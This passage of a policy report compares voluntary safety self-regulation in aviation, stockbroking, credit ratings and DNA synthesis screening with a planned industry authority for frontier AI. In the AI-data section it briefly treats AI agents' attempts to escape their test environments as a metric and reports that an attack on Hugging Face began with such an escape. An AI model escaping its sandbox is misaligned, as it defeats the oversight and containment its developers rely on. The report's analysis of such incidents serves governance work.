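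The Army's zero has a different explanation. Army pilots flew over the same river but had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision, according to their brigade's safety manager. The Army encouraged them to report near misses but did not require it. The lack of reports could easily have been mistaken for evidence of safety.

Airliners and helicopters also had separate national safety teams. Those teams are now becoming part of a single US Aviation Safety Team, according to Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team*.

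### The Boeing 737 MAX

CAST's method relies on learning from aircraft already in service. A new design has no service record, so its safety depends much more on the checks before its first commercial flight. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do many of these checks on its behalf, and it delegated much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

Two of these aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. A congressional inquiry found in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had several times failed to tell the agency about important problems. Separately, Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

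Boeing was a member of CAST throughout, but membership could not replace an independent check of the design. A regulator that leaves such checks to the manufacturer may lack the knowledge to notice when they go wrong. CAST's American fatality figures exclude both crashes because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft.

### Do AI developers have comparable data?

Simpson and colleagues conclude from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI, because they draw on developers' expertise and resources. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators. One of the three researchers, Ortega (2025), has since proposed in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that the law should also require a system for dealing with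 incidents in deployed models that could threaten national security.

AI developers could in principle collect very good data, because they can record nearly everything a model does in testing, including in some cases the reasoning it writes before acting. The closest equivalent to an airline's near miss is probably an AI agent's attempt to escape its test environment. Developers could agree on a definition, count attempts per thousand test runs and see whether a new safeguard reduces them. The attack on Hugging Face began with such an escape, so the count would measure something that has already led to harm.

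Most of the data that developers publish are much less useful. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models and its figures for banned accounts. The reports can describe new methods of attack, but the company chooses which cases to include, and a rise in bans may mean more misuse or better detection. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement doesn't give outsiders the missing data. The Future Society (2026) reported on a meeting about serious AI incidents and found that definitions were inconsistent and that developers and others often detected incidents too late. By contrast, the FAA counts a near miss whenever two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided. Even with that definition, it failed to track the danger at Washington consistently.

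CAST could also work backwards from accidents. Its first team knew that early descents mattered because some had ended in crashes. AI developers have no comparable set of catastrophes to study, so they have to guess which odd model behaviors are early signs of catastrophe. This is easier for hacking, where incidents have already happened, and much harder for the harms that worry people most.

The airline approach suits deliberate misuse even less well. CAST had good reason to exclude all security-related events from its accident data, because accident hazards such as mountains don't adapt to safety measures. Criminals who use AI change their methods when a developer blocks one, so past incidents are a less reliable guide to future ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that AI capabilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what to measure than about what makes an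 aircraft airworthy. An airliner may fly for 25 years, whereas a developer may replace a model within months, before much evidence about it has accumulated.

Protecting those who report would also be more controversial. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, experts interviewed for Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) argued that good rules should make rapid disclosure more likely. Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI may discourage disclosure, but if reporting protected a company from punishment, a careless developer could use it to escape liability for harm to others. It would be easier to justify protecting the individual engineer who reports a mistake, much as airlines do, while leaving courts free to judge the company on other evidence.

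Protecting companies that report incidents would not by itself produce reports from companies that prefer to stay silent. The Substack writer harmoniousdiscourse claims in *The Courtesy Regime* that no law required either company to disclose the July attack. In aviation, by contrast, controllers must report certain losses of separation between aircraft, and the protected voluntary systems exist to collect what the compulsory reports miss.

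## Finance: a self-regulator with legal powers, and rating agencies paid by those they rate

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly hope to launch by early 2027, takes its design from American stockbroking. Stockbrokers have policed each other under government supervision since 1939, and through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) since 2007. FINRA is a private body, but federal law gives it powers that the Frontier Model Forum and the chemical association never had. Under the AI companies' current plan, the new authority would have FINRA's form but not those powers.

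### Where the plan came from

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that the US government would back and AI companies would fund, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body would test models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The rules would cover foreign and openly downloadable models too, but would exempt start-ups and universities.

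The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day or so. Amodei agreed with its direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis expected developers to volunteer because the "frontier" label would be prestigious. The label may attract a company that wants recognition, but it gives little reason to submit a model that might fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary.

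In September OpenAI confirmed the joint work and traced the idea to this proposal, but most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its article *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three companies were already talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. A later article there gave the tentative name and launch date, which Stan's publication, The Next Web, had not independently verified.

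李 gives the fullest account of the unnamed sources' claims. Besides its work on testing, incident reports and auditors, the authority would spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. The organisers had not decided whether it should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some organisers thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complex models.

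ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that the companies had approached two people about running the authority: Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. 李 also names both as candidates but says the companies had not formally approached everyone on the list. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, which has since agreed to evaluate OpenAI. As an adviser, she would be helping a body that certifies auditors while running an organisation that might seek its certification.

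According to 李, the companies lost the federal oversight they had wanted after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. Meta and Nvidia did sign the less intrusive White House accord.

Since then the companies' leaders have asked for more than a private authority could deliver. On 30 November Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block the training or release of a model. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. VandeHei and Allen wrote in early December that the preceding eleven weeks had produced no new laws and "no real enforcement".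 By then the authority's planned launch was only weeks or months away, but the firm dates that the companies had publicly accepted were those in the accord.

### The cartel charge

The "cartel" accusation came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, the day after Amodei's September essay. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, questions who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the three companies, which gives Gomez a motive to object, but competitors are also the most likely to be harmed if he is right. 李 reports a similar worry that the authority could raise a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

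A cartel is normally an agreement among rivals to raise prices or limit output. An agreement among three companies on how to test whether a model helps with a biological weapon need not do either. The legal risk grows if they use the test to keep out a competitor or agree to slow down.

The US Supreme Court considered the first problem in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private fire-safety association was deciding whether its electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law, should allow plastic pipes for wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and they won by four votes. The Court upheld a verdict against the largest steel-pipe maker, even though the association had formally followed its own rules. Companies can therefore be liable for damages if they manipulate the vote on a safety standard, even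 when the standard itself is lawful.

Ten years earlier, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court had rejected safety as an excuse for limiting competition. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a trade group could not overrule it. A court could reject an agreement among AI developers to delay new models on the same ground, however good their reasons.

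Hassabis's design addresses part of Gomez's objection. An independent majority on the board would make it harder for the founders to rig a vote, open-source developers would have a voice, and start-ups would not have to pay for tests. Amodei has conceded that companies may need the government's help to slow down. He suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

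Government supervision could provide similar protection, as it has for stock exchanges. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their telephone links with a Texas dealer. The exchange had given him no explanation or hearing, and no regulator had reviewed the order. In 1975 the Court let the same exchange fix its members' commissions, an obvious restraint on competition, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the rates. The AI authority's position would probably be closer to the 1963 case. Without federal oversight, it would have less protection if a company it harmed sued.

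### How FINRA works

Congress allowed brokers to form regulated associations in 1938, and in 1983 it required nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to one. FINRA is the only such association available to ordinary brokers. It oversees roughly 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 people, who generally have to pass an exam and register before they can sell investments.

Member firms pay FINRA fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's examiners visit firms, going more often to those they consider riskier, and can demand documents and testimony. FINRA can bar a broker from the industry just for refusing. If the examiners find a serious violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a hearing panel. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

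FINRA's penalties range from small fines to expulsion. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, the largest penalty it had imposed up to then. The charges included giving customers false information and letting the app's systems fail during heavy trading. FINRA expels only a few firms in a typical year but bars far more individuals.

The SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit new rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment before approving or rejecting them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules, inspect its work and remove its directors. People from outside the industry must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

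| | FINRA | A purely voluntary AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires it | Companies choose whether to join and can leave |
| Fees | A cost of staying in business | A company can stop paying by leaving |
| Inspection | Examiners can demand records and bar people who refuse | Examiners see what members have agreed to show |
| Fines | The firm must pay or leave the industry | A contract could allow fines, but a company could refuse to sign it |
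| Expulsion | The firm can no longer deal with the public | The company can keep selling its models |
| Rules | The SEC approves them after public comment | The authority approves its own |

The biggest difference is the effect of expulsion. A brokerage that FINRA expels loses its whole business, whereas an AI company that left the planned authority would lose only the benefits of membership. Those benefits could become valuable if large customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with non-members, much as nuclear operators need insurance that INPO can put at risk. Nobody has announced such an arrangement for AI. Until somebody does, the strictest rule the authority can enforce is roughly the strictest one its least willing member would accept rather than leave.

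### Brokers with public records of misconduct

FINRA also runs a free website, BrokerCheck, where anyone can look up a broker's past employers, customer complaints, criminal cases and regulatory penalties. The site gives no overall grade, but it lets customers avoid brokers with bad records.

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru used this information to measure misconduct among about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted an adviser as having a misconduct record if, for example, a regulator had imposed a penalty or a customer had won or settled a complaint. About 7% of advisers had such a record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did.

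Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more, so the public records would have helped customers predict it. Employers did react to misconduct, and about half of the advisers who committed it left their firm within a year, compared with about a fifth of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year. On these figures, about 72% of advisers who committed misconduct were still working in the industry a year later.

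Their new employers tended to be firms where more of the existing staff had misconduct records. Misconduct was also more common at firms that served ordinary households and in counties with many older or less educated residents. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't check records, while others protect their reputations by hiring more carefully. If so, publishing the records helps customers who look them up, but those who don't are still served by the firms most willing to hire offenders.

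These numbers include some innocent people, because a firm may settle a weak complaint to avoid the cost of fighting it. They also leave out misconduct that nobody reported. They don't show how advisers would have behaved without FINRA, since everyone in the study worked under its rules. Still, the study shows that an industry can have many repeat offenders despite compulsory membership, public records and a regulator with the power to bar people.

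The public record is also incomplete because brokers can ask arbitrators to delete complaints from it. Honigsberg and Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers whose requests succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Deletion was evidently removing useful warnings along with false accusations. In 2023 FINRA made deletion harder by requiring a unanimous decision from three specially trained arbitrators in most cases.

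### Can a private body hold such powers?

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, has challenged FINRA's powers as violating the US Constitution, arguing that a private organisation was exercising government power without enough government control. FINRA tried to expel the firm through a fast-track procedure after accusing it of violating an earlier order to stop overcharging its customers.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington partly agreed. Two of the three judges held that FINRA probably could not put Alpine out of business before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but they let the disciplinary hearing go ahead. The third judge thought FINRA's enforcement as a whole was probably unconstitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left the preliminary ruling in place. That ruling did not settle every question about FINRA's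 powers, and FINRA continues to regulate brokers.

The case matters for AI because legal powers come with constitutional limits. If Congress gave the AI authority power to keep a model off the market, a government agency would probably need to be able to review the decision before it took effect. A voluntary authority avoids this problem because it has no government power.

Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, has a different worry about government review, that the president could control the regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, cites a Supreme Court decision in June that, on his account, put every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the president's control. The Treasury has proposed a "FINRA for AI" that would report to one of its officials, whom Gadinis fears the president could dismiss at will. The SEC, which supervises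 FINRA, is now open to the same pressure.

He prefers the way accountants set their standards. An international committee began writing them in 1973, and the profession ran it for its first 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it became independent. From 2001 its members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation. Securities regulators later gained a say over appointments but not over the rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require these standards.

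This history suggests that an industry group can become more independent when it needs something from a regulator. The SEC could offer the accountants recognition, and the AI authority's founders may want an antitrust exemption badly enough to accept similar conditions. However, independent standards don't guarantee independent auditors. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, and after the 2001 Enron scandal Congress had to create a separate body to inspect those who audit listed companies.

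### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had the same problem with payment. An agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the highest grade. Until about 1970, investors paid for these grades by subscribing to the agencies' manuals. The agencies then began to charge the issuers, the companies and banks that sold the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share manuals without paying.

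Issuers needed the grades because regulators had written them into law. Many banks, insurers and funds could hold certain bonds only if a recognised agency had graded them highly enough, or had to keep more capital against bonds with low grades. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominated the market.

In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and divided the repayments into layers. Investors in the top layer were paid first, and those in the bottom layer took the first losses. Banks wanted as much of each bundle as possible to be rated AAA, because AAA securities sold for more. A bank could show its plan to several rating agencies, learn what ratings each was likely to give, and hire the most generous. The agencies it turned down received little or nothing for their work.

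Suppose one agency would rate 75% of a $1 billion bundle of mortgages AAA and another would rate 80% AAA. The bank can sell $50 million more of its securities at the highest grade if it hires the second agency. The first agency can keep its standards and lose the fee, or find a reason to rate more of the bundle AAA. Most mortgage deals also came from a small number of banks, so an agency that offended one of them risked losing a lot of business.

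The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The ratings were wrong, but they could have been honest mistakes. The agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, and many investors with their own money at stake made the same error.

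### Did payment distort the grades?

A change in who paid for ratings in the 1970s helps to separate bias from error. Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970, and S&P in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the grades both agencies gave the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging too, its grades rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, as one would expect if money was the reason.

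Both agencies were grading the same bonds, so a change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers cannot easily explain this result. It would be a strange coincidence if S&P had changed its methods in 1974 for some other reason and the new methods happened to favour its most lucrative clients.

Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations from the mortgage era, securities that banks often built out of parts of other mortgage securities. One leading agency frequently graded a larger share of a security AAA than its own model supported, and the securities with the largest of these adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. If the adjustments had reflected useful knowledge that the model lacked, those securities should have held up at least as well as the others.

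More competition among rating agencies can make this problem worse. Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) studied the period in which Fitch grew into a serious rival to the two larger agencies. As Fitch gained market share, the other agencies' grades for corporate bonds rose and became worse at predicting default. Competition usually rewards businesses for pleasing their customers, and the bond issuers who paid the agencies wanted high grades.

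### What the reforms changed

After the crash, governments made the agencies disclose more and punished some of their past conduct. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office at the SEC to examine the agencies every year and required federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states that it had misled investors. Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million two years later.

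The evidence that this made grades more accurate is weak. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the act, agencies gave corporate bonds lower grades but also issued more false warnings, and investors reacted less to their downgrades. The agencies seemed to be grading pessimistically to protect themselves from blame, which is no more informative than grading generously. The study covers only corporate bonds and the first few years after the act, so it provides little evidence about whether mortgage ratings improved.

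One attempt to make the agencies legally responsible for their ratings failed almost immediately. Dodd-Frank exposed them to greater liability if issuers quoted their ratings in official sales documents. The agencies refused to let issuers quote the ratings, and because the SEC required ratings in the documents for some securities, the market for those securities froze. The SEC's staff quickly stopped enforcing the requirement. The agencies could defeat the new rule because regulators had made their ratings so necessary.

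Issuers still choose and pay the main agencies. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a system in which a board would assign an agency to each new complex security. This would have stopped issuers from shopping for grades, much as random assignment of auditors did for factories in Gujarat. The final law instead required the SEC to study the plan. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never introduced the system. One objection was that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, a problem that Gujarat addressed with independent rechecks.

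The planned AI authority would face a similar choice once it had certified several auditors. It could let developers pick and pay their own auditors, or it could collect the fees from developers and assign the auditors itself. The second option would require its members' consent but not a law.

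## DNA synthesis: companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences

Like AI developers, DNA synthesis companies have customers who are nearly all harmless, but a very rare one might want the product for a weapon. A researcher types in a sequence of DNA's four chemical "letters", and the company makes the DNA and posts it in a vial. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026) reports prices as low as 7 to 9 cents a letter. Laboratories use the DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial enzymes.

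A few DNA sequences come from dangerous viruses or carry the instructions for a toxin. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook showed that they could make infectious poliovirus starting from synthetic DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Turning DNA into a working virus takes a lot of skill, and there are other ways to get a pathogen. But a supplier can check the order and the customer's identity before making the DNA.

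### How the industry began to screen

Some companies screened orders from the start, but many did not. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech tried out software that compared orders with the genomes of the pathogens the US government considers most dangerous. In June 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to have a piece of the smallpox genome, 78 of its roughly 185,000 letters, delivered to a house in London. The piece was harmless, but the story embarrassed the industry.

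That summer, Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to harmonise their precautions and lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

A second attempt turned into what *Nature* called a "standards war". In 2009 a group founded by five German firms was finishing a code under which software would compare each order with a public database and a human expert would examine the closest match. In July two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automated check against a list of worrying sequences. This was faster and avoided the high cost of experts' time, but it would miss more. Critics attacked the idea, and the two companies dropped it by September. On 19 November 2009 they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and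 Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which still sets the industry's voluntary standard.

### What members promise

The standard is called the Harmonized Screening Protocol. According to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a research programme on detecting AI-designed pathogens, the IGSC has updated it twice, in response to advances in screening, AI and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory). The current version, the third, dates from September 2024. The protocol has three main parts:

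- **The sequence.** Members compare the whole of every gene order with the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and with public databases, as the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* set out at the launch.
- **The customer.** Members check who is buying. They supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories that do legitimate research, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*.
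- **Records.** Members keep records of orders and checks for at least eight years, so that investigators can trace a suspicious product later.

Members also promise to refuse and report orders that fail these checks. A company must show that it can screen orders before it joins, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from an American research consortium, notes that no later test is required. An executive at a DNA supplier called the arrangement "largely an honor system" in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The IGSC therefore tests companies before admitting them, which Responsible Care did not, but it doesn't inspect them repeatedly as INPO does.

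The IGSC had 23 members in 2022, and its share of the market is uncertain. When it was founded, GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that the five founders made 80% of all synthesized genes. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) gave them 80% of the synthetic DNA market. That is a broader claim, because most suppliers at the time sold short strands and whole genes made up only a small part of the market. Neither explained the calculation, and the number seems to have come from the companies. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) attributes a majority of the world's gene synthesis capacity to the IGSC but gives no percentage.

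### What screening costs

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* names cost as a major barrier to wider screening. It cites an estimate that checking whether a customer is legitimate costs £0.95 per order of more than 200 letters. A supplier with 500,000 such orders a year would spend £475,000. At the prices above, a 1,000-letter gene sells for $70 to $90, so the check costs 1% to 2% of the price. On a 300-letter order it costs about 5%, which could be a large part of the profit.

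Screening also takes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told the radio station KBIA that the price of genes keeps falling while the cost of screening is "kind of fixed". Software handles most orders, but a highly paid employee has to investigate anything that resembles a dangerous sequence. If the price of that 300-letter order halved, the same £0.95 screening cost would be about 10% of the new price.

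A supplier may lose more money from the delay screening causes than from the check itself. A scientist who needs a gene this week may not wait while the supplier asks questions, and the executive in The Scientist points out that a firm that skips screening may win the order. A non-member that does this free-rides on the companies that screen.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, a free automated service that checks orders without revealing customers' designs. Its developers argue that, with free screening available, governments reluctant to put their own companies at a disadvantage could start to regulate. Companies would still have to pay employees to investigate matches.

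### One careless supplier is enough

Partial membership limits the IGSC more than it limited Responsible Care. If chemical plants that produce 80% of an industry's pollution halve their emissions, the total falls by 40% even if the other plants change nothing. If 80% of DNA suppliers screen perfectly and the rest don't screen at all, a malicious buyer who picks one supplier at random has an 80% chance of being refused. But the buyer can keep trying other suppliers until one fills the order.

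*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Big Chinese companies, including BGI, take part in the IGSC even though China has no national guidance on screening. Coverage of large firms is therefore fairly good, but the buyers governments worry about most have a strong reason to look for a small supplier. AI developers face much the same problem, since someone refused by one model can try another.

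Reporting flagged orders, rather than only refusing them, can make a big difference when a buyer tries several suppliers. Suppose every supplier screens and each has an independent 90% chance of flagging a dangerous order. If suppliers only refuse flagged orders, a buyer who tries five suppliers has about a 41% chance that at least one will fill the order. If suppliers also report every flagged order to the police, the same buyer has a 90% chance of being reported after one order and a 99% chance after two. In practice, suppliers' failures are unlikely to be independent, because several may use the same software. Epstein and colleagues also note that companies find it awkward to report their own customers, and Mehta and Hopkins think that mistrust between the United States and China hinders the exchange of warnings.

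Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, aims to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants companies and governments to keep enough information private that a bad actor can't tell which suppliers are lax. That concern is a reasonable argument against publishing grades for individual suppliers, and it is stronger than INPO's argument for secrecy, because a terrorist could use poor grades to choose a supplier.

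### Do the companies catch problem orders?

There is no public record of an attack with DNA from a commercial supplier, but such attacks would be extremely rare even without screening, so their absence is weak evidence that screening works. Researchers have therefore tested screening directly, by placing test orders or running sequences through the screening software.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, discusses a 2023 test by Edison and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With the FBI's knowledge, they ordered material related to the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped it. Each item was legal to sell, so the suppliers had not broken the law. The researchers had also designed the orders to be hard to catch, so the 5% catch rate is not an estimate of how often suppliers catch more obvious orders.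 But a determined buyer would also try to avoid detection, and IGSC membership evidently did not prepare the industry for such a buyer.

The other major test examined the screening software. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, producing more than 70,000 variants. The four screening systems they tested did not reliably recognise the genetic sequences for these variants. The researchers worked with the software's makers to fix this, after which the systems caught an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to work like the originals.

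Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers ran their tests entirely on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. The 97% is therefore a catch rate for sequences that a model predicted would be harmful. But the software's makers released their fixes before the paper appeared, and the researchers restricted access to the sensitive details. This is probably the field's best example of voluntary cooperation changing practice. It resembles CAST's work on aircraft that flew into the ground. It was also easier than enrolling hundreds of suppliers, because one improved program can protect every company that installs it.

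The repair will not last indefinitely. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may already have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. Someone has to pay for the updates and make sure that suppliers install them, but the protocol only tests suppliers once, when they join, and that test covers neither task.

For about 15 years after they first promised to screen orders, IGSC members had no agreed way to measure how well they did it either. EBRC's *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening* (2024), which announced a joint project with the US standards agency NIST, said that companies lacked the tools to evaluate their screening systems. An IGSC working group had started on a shared set of test sequences, but *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that accuracy is hard to assess because experts disagree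 about which sequences count as risky.

### Turning a voluntary standard into a condition of funding

The US government issued its first guidance on screening in 2010. It chose voluntary guidance partly because it could update this more easily than a law. In 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had suggested a stronger approach, requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. The Biden administration adopted this idea in a 2023 order. Science Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* quotes an official explanation of the order that promised "powerful incentives".

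The incentives are strong because the government pays for so much biology. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded organisations make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. A supplier that refused to screen could lose most of its American business, a far larger loss than expulsion from the IGSC. The rule also removes much of the competitive disadvantage for companies that screen, and Gronvall says that screening "becomes an advantage".

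Under the 2024 framework, suppliers declared publicly that they complied, and from 26 April 2025 funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that had done so. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, for example, makes this declaration on its *Sequence Screening* page. These declarations were the companies' own statements, much like the annual forms of early Responsible Care.

The framework had barely taken effect when President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. The advocacy group ARI had warned in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken companies' reasons to invest, and had asked Congress to put the rules into law. In October 2026, Ram noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that a stricter stage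 of the old framework was due to take effect in 11 days and that the promised guidance still had not appeared.

The White House published a replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Recipients of federal money for life sciences must buy DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. NIST will also send them test orders, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

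*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of *Science*'s coverage, reports that biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gronvall noted that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use.

| | Position at the end of 2026 | Who must screen | Penalty |
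|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Buyers can lose federal funding |
| European Union | Proposed law, adoption expected in 2027 | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of yearly global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; screening is voluntary | None |

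The American policy also affects foreign suppliers, because they want American customers too. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, though they were considering requirements for the whole American market.

A funding condition gives most companies a financial reason to screen, but it does much less to solve the weakest-supplier problem. A company that sells only to private customers can still ignore it, and a malicious buyer is unlikely to be spending a federal grant. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Some suppliers will probably screen every order because running two systems is inconvenient, but the policy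 doesn't require this.

Only a law could cover the remaining suppliers, and large American synthesis companies have endorsed one. They have reason to, since they already pay for screening and a law would impose the same cost on their cheaper rivals. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules could entrench large firms, and suggest publicly available standards and a competitive market in screening services to help small firms comply.

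Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would make screening compulsory. It provides for audits and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. A related House bill followed in August. Another House bill would instead support voluntary standards "without regulation", according to the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* page. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the two bills that would require screening merged and passed early in the next Congress. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, because bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

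## Short security standards for many firms, and their AI counterparts

DNA screening protects the public only if nearly every supplier does it, whereas a firm that installs its software updates is safer even if other firms don't. A basic cybersecurity standard can therefore do some good when only some firms adopt it, but its designers still have to balance strict rules against wide membership. The British government chose a very short standard, while the payment card companies wrote a long one and made it hard for shops to refuse.

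### Cyber Essentials

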